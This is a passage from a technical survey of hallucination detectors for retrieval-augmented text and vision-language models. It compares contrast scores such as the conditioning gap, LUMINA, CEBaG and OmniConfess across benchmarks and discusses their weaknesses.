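Xie and colleagues describe an article in which Tiger Woods practices at Augusta on Monday. The summary calls him "the American", which is true but isn't stated in the article. CoCo gives "American" a score of 0.03, compared with 0.41 for "Augusta" and 0.63 for "Monday". On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, CoCo's correlation with human ratings was 0.59 when it masked whole sentences, compared with 0.49 for the best other metric. On the one-sentence summaries in the XSum dataset, the figures were only 0.24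 and 0.20.

CoCo also seems to reward copying. *The Exploration of Knowledge-Preserving Prompts for Document Summarisation* (2023) found that CoCo scored summaries that reused the article's exact words higher than reworded ones that were often more accurate. *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks* (2021) adapted CoCo to long answers based on retrieved documents, a setting close to RAG.

### Scores from general-purpose models

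Jia, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model*, replaced the summarization model with LLaMA-7B, which had no special training for the task. Their score, FFLM, combines three comparisons:

- The gap term is the conditioning gap of the summary, with more weight on tokens that are probable given the article.
- The reverse term measures how much the summary raises the probability of the article.
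- The copy term measures how the summary's probability changes when the prompt contains a copy of the summary as well as the article. A supported summary should gain little from the copy, because the article already makes it probable.

FFLM outperformed ChatGPT on five of six benchmarks for detecting inconsistent summaries. But the gap term contributed little to its agreement with human ratings, as the rank correlations (times 100) for each term alone show:

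| Summaries | Gap term | Reverse term | Copy term | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK, CNN/Daily Mail | 26.4 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 56.0 |
| QAGS, CNN/Daily Mail | 7.5 | 28.1 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| SummEval | 20.5 | 26.3 | 46.3 | 46.9 |
| FRANK, XSum | 19.2 | 11.2 | 23.3 | 25.3 |
| QAGS, XSum | 21.3 | 3.2 | 18.0 | 27.1 |

The copy term may provide little contrast and mostly measure how probable the summary is given the article. A model can easily repeat text it has just read, so the summary's probability with the copy in place is probably close to 1 whether or not the article supports the summary. The success of FFLM is therefore weak evidence for the conditioning gap. However, the gap term did relatively well on a category of errors that includes details from outside the article, which one would expect the language prior to produce.

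Results for chat replies were much better. *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation* (Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested a score called PMI-Faith on replies meant to be based on a document. PMI-Faith is the summed gap, with the earlier conversation included in both conditions. On BEGIN, a set of 11,059 labeled replies, it had an AUC of 0.907 with a scoring model of only 560 million parameters, compared with 0.804 for the best competing metric, a simple measure of word overlap. Leaving out the earlier conversation lowered PMI-Faith's AUC to 0.861, probably because many short replies make sense only as a response to the previous message.

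However, detecting unsupported replies in BEGIN may be easier than detecting invented details, because Nandwani and colleagues grouped generic replies with unsupported ones. A generic reply such as "I'm not sure about that" has a small gap with almost any document, so the score can identify it without any claim being checked.

ConSens, the score from Vankov and colleagues, compares an answer's perplexity without the context, *P*<sub>E</sub>, with its perplexity given the context, *P*<sub>C</sub>, and rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1:

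$$\text{ConSens} = \frac{2}{1+e^{-r}} - 1 = \frac{P_E - P_C}{P_E + P_C}, \qquad r = \log\frac{P_E}{P_C}$$

Most definitions of perplexity average the words' log-probabilities, but ConSens averages the perplexities of the individual words, so one very improbable word can determine the result. In the earlier example about David Baker, the sentence about designing proteins gets a ConSens score of 0.91, but would get 0.76 if ConSens averaged the log-probabilities.

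Vankov and colleagues ran three experiments:

| Experiment | ConSens AUC | GPT-4 judge AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Separate answers that ChatGPT wrote with a Wikipedia excerpt from answers it wrote without one | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Separate a full abstract from the same abstract without the two sentences behind the question, for a fixed answer | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Detect the removal of the correct abstract from three retrieved ones | 0.88 | 0.91 |

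These are good results for a scorer with one billion parameters, but all three experiments measure dependence on the source more than support from it. An answer that ChatGPT wrote without the excerpt may still agree with it. In the other two experiments, the answer stays the same and only the context changes. None of the three experiments tests whether the score can find a false sentence in an answer that otherwise follows its source.

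### Scoring one sentence at a time

Bouke ran that test on three benchmarks, treating consecutive groups of sentences from the source as the five passages to remove.

| Benchmark | Material | Answers | Sentences | Unsupported sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Summaries, descriptions of data, answers to questions | 600 | 4,191 | 534 |
| TofuEval | Summaries of meetings | 884 | 2,415 | 446 |
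| RAGBench | Short answers in six subject areas | 598 | 2,951 | 776 |

Bouke assigns each source document entirely to either the development set or the test set. Sentences about the same document share facts and wording, so a trained classifier could otherwise do well by recognizing a document it had seen before. The six scorers have 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and none generated the answers.

On RAGTruth, the gap had an AUC of 0.717 to 0.745, depending on the scorer, compared with 0.597 to 0.666 for perplexity in the full condition and about 0.55 for sentence length. The run without the source therefore adds information beyond the scorer's confidence. The choice of scorer mattered little. Two models with fewer than 2 billion parameters reached 0.717, and the best scorer, a 14-billion-parameter model, reached 0.745. With that model, the gap's AUC was 0.700 on TofuEval and 0.603 on RAGBench.

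Bouke also compared scoring each sentence separately with scoring the whole answer:

| Benchmark | Sentences ranked by their own gap | Sentences ranked by the answer's mean gap | Answers ranked by their lowest sentence gap | Answers ranked by their mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.745 | 0.690 | 0.814 | 0.736 |
| TofuEval | 0.700 | 0.668 | 0.697 | 0.608 |
| RAGBench | 0.603 | 0.535 | 0.643 | 0.604 |

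The advantage in ranking sentences is unsurprising, because a whole-answer score is the same for every sentence in an answer. The advantage in ranking answers suggests that one sentence with a low gap is a better sign of an unsupported claim than a low average gap. But that advantage was not statistically significant on RAGBench, or on RAGTruth with the smaller scorers.

Even a sentence may be too large a unit. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) used RAGTruth's labels to study the tokens within unsupported spans, which are typically six to eight tokens long. Entropy and perplexity separated the first token of a span from supported tokens with an AUC close to 0.8, but the AUC for later tokens was only slightly above 0.5. Once a model has started an invented name, the rest is easy to predict. Snel and Oh didn't test the gap between probabilities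 with and without the source, but the same effect would make it small for later tokens whether or not the source supports them.

The contrast can also wrongly flag supported text, because a fact's second mention may have almost the same probability with and without the source. *CORTEX* (2026) tracks how information from the documents passes through earlier tokens of the answer. It compares the model's internal representations with and without the documents, then smooths the results so that neighboring tokens tend to get the same label. This reduced false alarms on tokens whose evidence had already appeared in the answer.

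### Additions and contradictions

RAGTruth's annotators distinguished between details that the source doesn't contain and claims that it contradicts. Contradictions should be easier to find, because the source can make them less probable, which gives them a negative gap. An invented detail that fits the topic may have a positive gap.

In Bouke's results, a trained classifier that combines the gap with five other measures of the source's effect, along with perplexity and sentence length, had an AUC of 0.770 for additions and 0.777 for contradictions. Its overall AUC was 0.773, compared with 0.745 for the gap alone. The classifier detects both kinds of error about equally well, but the gap alone may not.

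The same classifier scored 0.800 on question answering, 0.775 on summaries and 0.736 on descriptions of data. Each task had only 37 to 121 unsupported sentences, too few to rank the tasks.

### Trained verifiers and model judges

Fact-checking models address support more directly than the gap does, because they compare what a sentence means with what the source states. Bouke tested five such alternatives on the same sentences and passages. Natural language inference (NLI) models judge whether one text implies another. AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained to check claims against a document. ContextCite removes random parts of the source many times and estimates how much each part contributes to a sentence. The judge was a 14-billion-parameter language model with a prompt asking whether the source supported the sentence. The table shows the AUC for the best version of each method:

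| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| Classifier with gap, perplexity and length | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| Gap | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| NLI | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |

The judge was the most accurate on every benchmark, and by a wide margin on meeting summaries. The gap's advantages are that it needs no labeled training data and, with a small scorer, much less computation than the judge.

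A weak detector can still be useful if it catches errors that a stronger one misses. To test this, Bouke trained classifiers that combined each verifier's score with the six measures of the source's effect. On RAGTruth, adding the measures helped verifiers that read one passage at a time. NLI rose from 0.721 to 0.793, AlignScore from 0.765 to 0.815 and MiniCheck from 0.792 to 0.832. ContextCite rose from 0.736 to 0.765. But MiniCheck with the full context stayed at about 0.83, and the judge fell slightly, from 0.853 to 0.844.

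Adding the measures to single-passage MiniCheck gave almost exactly the same AUC as MiniCheck alone with the full context, so the measures may mainly supply the wider source context that a single passage lacks. They didn't significantly improve any verifier on RAGBench, and on TofuEval they lowered the judge's AUC from 0.881 to 0.851.

Detectors trained on a model's internal activations perform about as well as full-context MiniCheck. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) runs the answer through a separate model and applies a trained classifier to that model's activations. Each of the seven models tested reached a best AUC between 0.814 and 0.837 on RAGTruth, although the largest had 18 times as many parameters as the smallest. The classifiers were trained on RAGTruth's own labels and may not do as well on new material. *RAGognizer* (2026) reports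 that LettuceDetect, another trained detector, performs well on the type of data it was trained on but worse on other types.

Even the trained detectors make many mistakes. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five detectors, including a model fine-tuned for the task, on RAG benchmarks with naturally occurring errors. Every F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was below 0.7.

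### How often the returned passage supports the sentence

Bouke also uses the leave-one-out drop to choose a passage to show the reader as possible evidence. A model judge rated the chosen passages for 556 supported sentences and found full support in 36.9% of cases and partial support in 51.3%. A random passage from the same source gave full or partial support in only 16.4%. Three human annotators checked 120 supported sentences and found full support for 58% and at least partial support for 82.5%.

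The method is therefore fairly good at finding where a supported sentence came from, but the checks didn't include unsupported sentences. Some passage always has the largest drop, so the method can return one for an invented sentence too. A reader may trust the invented sentence more if a passage on the same topic appears beside it.

### Recall from memory

The contrast can wrongly flag supported facts that the scorer can predict without the source, like "Berlin" in the earlier example. Bouke gives this as the main reason for the poor results on RAGBench, where many answers are short facts that a scorer might predict this way. A meeting summary contains far fewer such facts.

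Some other evidence fits this explanation. RAG systems often answer from memory. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested three commercial systems on 1,000 factual questions and found that they answered at rates from 16.7% to 98.1% when their documents couldn't support an answer. Larger models also tend to know more facts, and in the third experiment by Vankov and colleagues, the AUC fell steadily as the scorer grew, from 0.88 with 1 billion parameters to 0.82 with 70 billion. The other two experiments showed no such decline.

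But recall is probably not the whole explanation. MiniCheck fell from 0.831 on RAGTruth to 0.647 on RAGBench, and AlignScore fell almost as far. Both models score how well the text supports a claim, so remembered facts should affect them much less than they affect the gap. Most of the RAGBench sample also comes from PubMedQA, whose questions about biomedical research seem harder to answer from memory than questions about capital cities. The AUC on the PubMedQA part was about 0.61.

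Truncation is another possible cause. Bouke capped contexts at 1,800 tokens, which shortened 23.4% of the RAGBench cases and left as little as 11.7% of the longest contexts. If the cut removes the passage that supports a sentence, the model lacks that evidence both with and without the source, so the gap in probability is small even though the full source supports the sentence. The length limits also left 72 unsupported spans outside the scored text, compared with 13 on RAGTruth. Bouke didn't measure how much truncation affected the results.

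Long contexts may be difficult even without truncation. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, every detector's F1 was 0.09 to 0.23 lower on contexts of more than 5,000 characters than on short ones. RAGBench has the longest contexts of Bouke's three benchmarks. It also lacks the human span-level annotations that RAGTruth has, and label errors would lower every method's AUC. Scoring RAGBench again without truncation, and comparing facts from before and after the scorer's training, would show how much recall from training matters.

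### LUMINA

LUMINA, the method from Yeh and colleagues, combines two terms. The context term is the distance between the model's next-token distribution given the real documents and its distribution given random ones. The layer term is meant to measure how much the model relies on its own knowledge.

The context term uses maximum mean discrepancy with a kernel based on the cosine similarity between token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. With this kernel, the squared distance simplifies to

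$$\text{MMD}^2(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\left\| \sum_v \left[P(v) - Q(v)\right]\hat{e}_v \right\|^2$$

where *ê*<sub>v</sub> is the embedding of token *v*, scaled to length 1. The term is therefore large when the documents change the average meaning of the likely next tokens.

The layer term needs only the run with the real documents. A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and Yeh and colleagues convert the state after each layer into a provisional distribution over the vocabulary. They then measure how far the probability of the model's eventual top choice still is from its final value:

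$$R = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l\left(1 - \min\{p_l/p_L,\, 1\}\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l/H_l}$$

Here *p*<sub>l</sub> is the probability of that token after layer *l*, *p*<sub>L</sub> is its final probability, and *H*<sub>l</sub> is the entropy of the provisional distribution. *R* is high when the prediction settles only in late layers. Yeh and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the layers are adding information the model learned in training. LUMINA subtracts the context term from the layer term, with equal weights, and averages the result over the answer. A high score suggests that the answer contains unsupported claims.

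To check this interpretation, they tested whether the layer term was higher for answers written without documents than for those written with them, and higher for descriptions of data than for summaries. The layer term passed both tests on all four models, and the context term also passed its own tests. But the tests used more than 65,000 tokens, so even tiny differences would be statistically significant. For Mistral-7B, the context term separated summaries from answers to questions with a t-statistic of 6.2. If the two groups were the same size, that would be a difference of about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

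The table shows the AUC for detecting unsupported answers. ReDeEP is an earlier method that examines selected attention heads and layers. Entropy is averaged over the answer and doesn't require comparing probabilities with and without the source.

| Model | RAGTruth: LUMINA | RAGTruth: ReDeEP | RAGTruth: entropy | HalluRAG: LUMINA | HalluRAG: ReDeEP | HalluRAG: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
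| Llama2-7B | 0.765 | 0.727 | 0.696 | 0.915 | 0.677 | 0.910 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.857 | 0.806 | 0.768 | 0.917 | 0.765 | 0.783 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.745 | 0.750 | 0.707 | – | – | – |
| Mistral-7B | 0.769 | 0.762 | 0.761 | 0.990 | 0.787 | 0.919 |

LUMINA usually did best, but in two cases entropy came within 0.01 of it. The HalluRAG results seem to depend on very few answers. Yeh and colleagues' precision and recall figures are consistent with 79 answers per model, of which only 10 to 20 were unsupported. An AUC of 0.990 on so few answers could easily be lower on another sample.

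Yeh and colleagues also tested each term alone on RAGTruth, plotting the area under the precision-recall curve instead of AUC. The two terms together did better than either one alone for every model, and combining them improved the result for Llama2-13B by more than 10%. Yeh and colleagues give no AUC for the context term alone, so it is unclear how much of LUMINA's accuracy comes from comparing documents.

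An analysis of LUMINA's errors supports scoring sentences separately. GPT-5 classified 50 unsupported answers that LUMINA had missed, and attributed 64% of the misses to generally low scores on summaries. Most of such a summary follows the documents, so the unsupported part has little effect on the average score. Of 50 false alarms, GPT-5 attributed 32% to incorrect labels and 24% to poor documents.

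### Why distribution distances did worse than the gap

LUMINA's results seem to conflict with Bouke's. On RAGTruth, Bouke's two scores based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence had AUCs of only 0.65 and 0.61, compared with 0.745 for the gap with the same scorer and 0.66 for perplexity.

One likely reason is that JSD has no sign. Suppose a token has probability 0.60 with the source and 0.05 without it, and one other token has the remaining probability in each case. The gap is 2.48 nats and the JSD is 0.19. If the source instead lowers the token's probability from 0.60 to 0.05, the gap is −2.48 nats but the JSD is still 0.19. A contradicted claim can therefore look as dependent on the source as a supported one. JSD also rises when the source changes the probabilities of words that aren't in the answer.

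LUMINA's context term has both of these weaknesses, so something else must compensate for them. The layer term is the clearest candidate, since adding it improved the results for every model. Using random documents as the degraded input may also help, because they keep the prompt's layout roughly the same, whereas an empty prompt changes it and can shift the distribution at every token. LUMINA's distance also accounts for token similarity, so it gives less weight to harmless changes of wording than JSD does.

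Another difference between the two sets of results is that Bouke's JSD scores rank sentences, while LUMINA ranks whole answers, where averaging over many tokens reduces noise. When Bouke ranked whole RAGTruth answers, the AUC was 0.736 for the mean gap and 0.814 for the lowest sentence gap. LUMINA's range on RAGTruth, 0.745 to 0.857, is not much higher, though the two used different samples of answers.

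Whether the scoring model also wrote the answers probably matters less. Yeh and colleagues also had models score answers from other models, including GPT-4, and some scored these about as well as their own. Bouke left LUMINA out of the comparison because it needs access to the generator's internal states, but these results suggest that another open model could replace the generator. A direct test could then score the same sentences with LUMINA's context term, JSD and the gap, using both empty and random documents for each.

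## Tests of the contrast as a detector for answers about images

Most tests of the contrast on images use short answers, such as a phrase about a medical scan or the name of one object in a caption, so an invented detail is less likely to be lost in the average. However, models can often guess what an image shows from the question alone. Detectors also differ in whether a large gap counts as a good or a bad sign.

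### CEBaG on medical questions

Asadi and colleagues tested CEBaG on four medical models with 4 or 7 billion parameters. They took the questions from VQA-RAD (451 questions about radiology scans), SLAKE (1,061 questions) and PathVQA (1,000 questions about pathology images). They count 16 settings because they report VQA-RAD twice for each model, once for the 200 open-ended questions and once for all 451.

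The score combines the summed gap *G* with the spread *σ*, which is the standard deviation of the token log-probabilities with the image. For an answer of *n* tokens, it is

$$\text{CEBaG} = \sigma\left(1 + \frac{|G|}{n}\right)$$

A high score marks a likely hallucination. The labels came from GREEN, a language model that compares each answer with a reference answer, and any answer with a GREEN score below perfect counted as hallucinated. Clinicians did not check the labels. The table shows the AUC for CEBaG, with the AUC for VASE in brackets. VASE was the best of the rival methods that sample many answers.

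| Model | VQA-RAD, open-ended | VQA-RAD, all | SLAKE | PathVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4b-it | 0.610 (0.608) | 0.608 (0.576) | 0.719 (0.626) | 0.719 (0.615) |
| MedGemma-1.5-4b-it | 0.729 (0.601) | 0.669 (0.548) | 0.575 (0.595) | 0.666 (0.601) |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0.704 (0.617) | 0.677 (0.589) | 0.670 (0.599) | 0.820 (0.532) |
| LLaVA-Med-v1.5-Mistral-7B | 0.658 (0.684) | 0.621 (0.576) | 0.638 (0.574) | 0.776 (0.604) |

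CEBaG had an average AUC of 0.679, compared with 0.596 for VASE and 0.574 for semantic entropy, and it had the best AUC in 13 of the 16 settings. It also needs much less computation than VASE. But at that average AUC, it still misranks about a third of the pairs made up of one supported and one unsupported answer.

Most of the advantage over VASE comes from the spread *σ*, which needs only the run with the image and averaged an AUC of 0.670 on its own. The absolute gap per token, which measures the contrast, averaged 0.590 on its own. Combining the two improved on the spread in more than half of the settings and did worse in the rest, usually by a small amount. The contrast was most useful for MedGemma-1.5 on PathVQA, where the spread had an AUC of 0.579, the gap 0.708 and the combination 0.666.

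The spread may partly measure the length of the answer. A one-token answer has zero spread, so its CEBaG score is zero whatever the image. Longer answers mix easy and hard words, which increases the spread, and they also contain more that GREEN can mark as wrong.

Length could also explain an odd result for the average token probability, one of the baselines. Hallucinated answers from MedGemma-4b and HuatuoGPT-Vision tended to have higher average probabilities than other answers in all eight settings (AUCs from 0.305 to 0.464), when they should have had lower ones. The easily predicted words in long answers may have raised the average. The paper didn't include answer length as a baseline, so it's unknown how much length contributed to CEBaG's result.

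### The problem of direction

The CEBaG abstract describes hallucinated answers as only weakly sensitive to the image, yet the score rises with sensitivity. If a model invents a two-token diagnosis and gives each token a probability of 0.9 with and without the image, the spread and the gap are both zero, so the score is zero, the least suspicious value possible. Suppose the model also reads "left lung" correctly from a scan, giving the two tokens probabilities of 0.60 and 0.95 with the image and 0.20 and 0.90 without it. The spread is 0.23, the gap per token is 0.58 and the score is 0.36, so CEBaG ranks the correct answer as more suspicious than the invented one.

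The formula is based on the idea that a large shift may leave the model's uncertainty unresolved, which is plausible for some answers. But a tuning experiment by Asadi and colleagues suggests that no single rule fits every setting. They gave the gap an adjustable weight and used the test labels to choose the best value for each model and dataset. This raised the average AUC to 0.719, with weights ranging from −5, the limit of their search, to +2.75. The best single weight for all settings gave less than a quarter of that improvement. The tuning could also reverse the sign of the gap, so a negative weight doesn't by itself show which direction worked.

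If the gap alone was scored in the same direction as in the formula, its AUC of 0.590 means the image tended to shift hallucinated answers more than correct ones. Bouke found the opposite for text, where low gaps signaled unsupported sentences.

The medical questions themselves may explain the difference. In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues found that models kept 60% to 99% of their normal accuracy without images, depending on the benchmark, and kept the most on the medical ones, which included VQA-RAD. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On a held-out test, it beat the leading image models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. If the usual answer is so often right, many correct answers will match the language prior and have small gaps. A large gap may then mean the image pushed the model toward an unusual answer,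 which is more likely to be wrong.

Testing CEBaG on questions that need the image would help check this explanation. *Mirage* proposes a filter, B-Clean, that removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. B-Clean left about a quarter of the questions when applied to three benchmarks. On the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after filtering, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

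So the filter also selects questions on which the language prior is misleading. A detector that flags answers with small gaps could look unusually good on them, because the model has to overcome a wrong prior to answer correctly.

### Masking the region behind a word

Removing the whole image also removes the general scene, which can make an invented object plausible. A more specific test hides only the part of the image that a word seems to rely on. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, built a detector called CADMP around this idea. When a model names an object, CADMP works as follows:

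1. It records how the model's attention is spread over the image in each layer, as the model predicts the object's first token.
2. It computes the KL divergence between the attention maps of neighboring layers, which the paper calls attention drift.
3. It takes the map just before the largest drift and paints the 30% of the image with the highest attention gray.
4. It scores the same token again with the same preceding text, and subtracts the new probability from the original one.

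A small neural network then combines the drift values with the original probability, the masked probability and their difference. Wen and colleagues trained it on labeled examples and tested it on objects in captions of COCO images. The first row of the table below shows the results of ranking objects by their original probability, without training.

| Detector input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-4B |
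|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.715 | 0.636 | 0.618 |
| Original and masked probabilities, and their difference | 0.728 | 0.661 | 0.578 |
| Attention drift | 0.857 | 0.803 | 0.863 |
| Drift and all probabilities | 0.874 | 0.826 | 0.871 |

The full detector beat the best competing method on all three models, by 0.046 to 0.084 in AUC. But nearly all of its accuracy came from attention drift, which doesn't require masking anything. Adding the probabilities to the drift raised the AUC by only 0.008 to 0.023, and part of that gain may come from the original probability rather than the drop in probability, which Wen and colleagues did not test by itself.

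The size of the mask hardly mattered either. With LLaVA, the AUC stayed between 0.872 and 0.880 as the mask grew from 10% to 50% of the image. On POPE's yes-or-no questions, the full detector reached 0.811 to 0.825. The entropy of the model's answer, which needs one run and no training, reached 0.808 to 0.832.

The signal may be weak because attention doesn't reliably show which parts of the image matter. Woo and colleagues found that removing the image tokens with unusually high attention barely changed a model's predictions. It may also be weak because the rest of the scene can keep a word probable after the object has disappeared.

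Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) measured this second effect in *Seeing without Looking*, using open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without an image, seven models were 50–57% accurate on POPE, close to guessing. With 75% of the image blacked out, they were still 76–81% accurate. The models therefore needed an image, but they could often answer correctly with most of it hidden.

Lan and colleagues then edited only the object in the question, using images that contained it. The table shows the lowest and highest shares of "yes" answers among the models.

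| Image | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 93–99% |
| Object blacked out along its outline | 67–94% |
| Whole rectangle around the object blacked out | 44–84% |
| Object replaced with something else | 27–63% |

The first three rows cover seven models, and the last covers six. The outline of a hidden object can reveal what the object is, which may explain some of the "yes" answers in the second row but can't explain those in the last row, where every "yes" is wrong.

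Each edit lowered the log-odds of "yes" against "no", even where the answer did not change, so the probabilities can reveal a loss of evidence that the answer doesn't show. However, the log-odds generally stayed well above their level with no image. After an object has been replaced, "yes" is unsupported, but the gap measured against no image would still be large. If the gap is measured against a masked image instead, it can be small even when "yes" is correct, because the rest of the scene keeps "yes" probable.

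The choice of degraded image also affected how often models answered "unknown". When Lan and colleagues added that option, Qwen3-VL-32B selected it for 81% of images with heavy noise but never when the image was missing.

### Removing one kind of input at a time

*OmniConfess* (Rong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies the contrast to models that accept text, images, audio and video. It keeps the generated answer fixed and rescores it with one input removed at a time. The method is mainly meant to correct answers, but the same measurements can locate likely errors.

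At each token, OmniConfess compares the chosen word with an alternative, which is the opposite answer for yes-or-no questions and the model's next most probable token in free text. Let *F* be the log-odds of the chosen word against the alternative with all inputs, and *F*<sub>−m</sub> the same with input *m* removed. The contribution of that input is

$$\kappa_m = F - F_{-m}$$

This equals the chosen word's gap minus the alternative's gap, which is the same form as the margin in CONCOR. Computing CONCOR's margin requires knowing which option is correct, but OmniConfess compares the model's answer with its own alternative, so a running system can compute the difference without a label.

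Rules for each task specify which inputs are relevant, such as audio for a question about a sound. For yes-or-no questions, OmniConfess adds a correction to the score of the chosen answer. The correction is the summed contribution of the relevant inputs minus *F*, which makes the new log-odds

$$F + \left(\sum_{m\,\text{relevant}} \kappa_m - F\right) = \sum_{m\,\text{relevant}} \kappa_m$$

The original log-odds cancel, so the model's confidence has no effect on the decision. OmniConfess keeps an answer if the contributions of the relevant inputs add up in its favor and reverses it otherwise. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" are 3.0 with an image and 3.2 without it. "Yes" is much more likely than "no" in both runs, but the image's contribution is −0.2, so OmniConfess changes the answer to "no". Like the leave-one-out drop, the sum is unreliable when two inputs contain the same evidence.

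Despite this weakness, the correction worked well on a benchmark of 3,540 difficult examples from six datasets. With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, average F1 rose from 54.8 to 65.1, while context-aware decoding reached only 55.4. On PhD, a set of yes-or-no questions about images, F1 rose from 71.7 to 89.6. On two models with 30 billion parameters, average F1 rose by 6.3 and 8.5 points.

Three comparisons bear more directly on detection:

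- **Keeping the answer fixed.** The area under the precision-recall curve for finding wrong spans was 66.4 (out of 100) with a fixed answer and 47.3 when the model could write a new answer after each removal. This supports teacher forcing, though the figures aren't comparable with an AUC because they depend on how common errors are.
- **Removing inputs separately.** On a set of questions about audio and video, the unmodified model's recall differed by 51 points between questions whose answer was "yes" and those whose answer was "no". Pooling the inputs reduced the difference to 22 points, and measuring each input separately reduced it to 14.
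- **Choosing what to rewrite.** With the same number of corrections, choosing spans by their dependence on the inputs raised F1 by 8.9 points, compared with 4.0 for choosing them by confidence. Some of this advantage may come from the rewriting step, which also receives the dependence measurements.

Rong and colleagues also found that 20% of the tokens in hallucinated answers accounted for 82% of the total dependence on the input. This is further evidence against averaging over an answer, and it shows that hallucinated answers can contain tokens that depend strongly on the input. They did not report the same figure for correct answers, so it is unclear whether the pattern distinguishes hallucinated answers from correct ones.

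The extra runs raised the average time per question from 2.2 to 5.4 seconds on PhD, and from 20.6 to 35.1 seconds on the questions about audio and video.

### Changing the claim instead of the scan

A detector can also leave the image unchanged and compare the claim with a contradictory one. Song, Qin and colleagues (2026) do this for CT and MRI scans in *Detecting Clinical Hallucinations in LVLMs via Counterfactual Visual Grounding Uncertainty*. They use GPT-4.1-mini to extract the findings and body parts that a response mentions. A separate model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 33,266 labeled examples, then draws a box around each one. It also draws a box for a counterfactual description of something that should be somewhere else or absent, such as "right kidney" instead of "left kidney".

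Let *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ be the model's confidence in the boxes for the original and counterfactual descriptions, and let IoU be the area where the boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. The suspicion score is

$$U = 1 - \left(s^+ - \text{IoU} \cdot s^-\right)$$

In one example, a response mentions "a normal right kidney" that the scan doesn't support. The confidence is 0.536 for the kidney and 0.954 for the counterfactual, "thoracic cavity". The reported score of 0.815 implies an overlap of about 0.37. Without the counterfactual, the score would be 0.464, below the paper's suggested threshold of about 0.6, so the detector would miss the error.

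The test set contained 1,904 pairs of images and reports from four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash. About half contained errors. On MRI scans, the detector found 92–97% of the errors, and 90–94% of its alarms were correct. On CT scans, it found only 60–63%, and 60–68% of its alarms were correct, not far above the roughly 50% expected from random alarms.

The ablation shows another reversal of direction. One version of the method measured confidence by how closely repeated boxes agreed. Its AUC was 0.881 with the counterfactual. Without it, the AUC fell to 0.357, which means the model located invented findings more consistently than real ones. Reversing the ranking would raise this to 0.643. A version that used the model's own probabilities as confidence had an AUC of 0.876 with the counterfactual and 0.840 without it. The benefit of the counterfactual therefore depends heavily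 on how the method measures confidence.

The test may also suit the method unusually well, because Song and colleagues produced the false reports using mutually exclusive labels, which the detector also uses to build its counterfactuals. Errors that models make on their own may not have such a clear opposite.

### When the answer is the same without the image

If a model gives the same answer with and without an image, it may have ignored the image, or the image may have supported the answer the model would have given anyway. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) treats such agreement as a sign that the model ignored the image. The paper labels an answer "mirage-like" if the model gives the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model responds without the image that it can't tell. It excludes cases where the model confidently gives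 different answers with and without the image.

They trained classifiers, called probes, on the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, to look for an internal sign of this behavior. Each training pair used the same image and two wordings of the same question, so that wording alone would not reveal the label. Linear probes that used only activations from the run with the image were right 57–81% of the time, while a classifier that used only the words of the answers was right 45–67% of the time. The activations from the image run therefore seem to contain some information about the label, although the probes' advantage was small in some tests.

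Probes using the difference between the activations with and without the image did much better on VQA-RAD, reaching 96–97% accuracy in the main test. This is weak evidence that the contrast can detect fabricated answers, because the labels depend partly on whether the model said the image was missing. A probe with access to the activations from the run without the image could detect that statement instead of any difference in how the model used the image.

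Ben-Levi and colleagues also propose that mirage-like answers have two causes: the model may answer from patterns in the text, or it may form internal representations of visual content that isn't there. To measure the first cause, they compared the log-probability of the correct answer given the real question with its log-probability given only "What is the answer?" The difference is a conditioning gap with the question as the source. For Ovis, it averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, so the wording of the VQA-RAD questions didn't help the model find the correct answer.

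They take this as a sign that false visual content matters more on VQA-RAD, but present the distinction as a hypothesis. The contrast can't separate the two causes, because in both cases the answer may be just as probable without the image.

### Dependence after the model has described the image

A small gap late in an answer may be harmless if the model has already written down what it needs, as with the surgeon's name in the earlier example. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, using Qwen2.5-VL-32B and artificial pictures of colored shapes. The model had to identify which quarter of the picture contained a certain shape, then count the objects of another color in that quarter, reasoning in writing before it gave the number.

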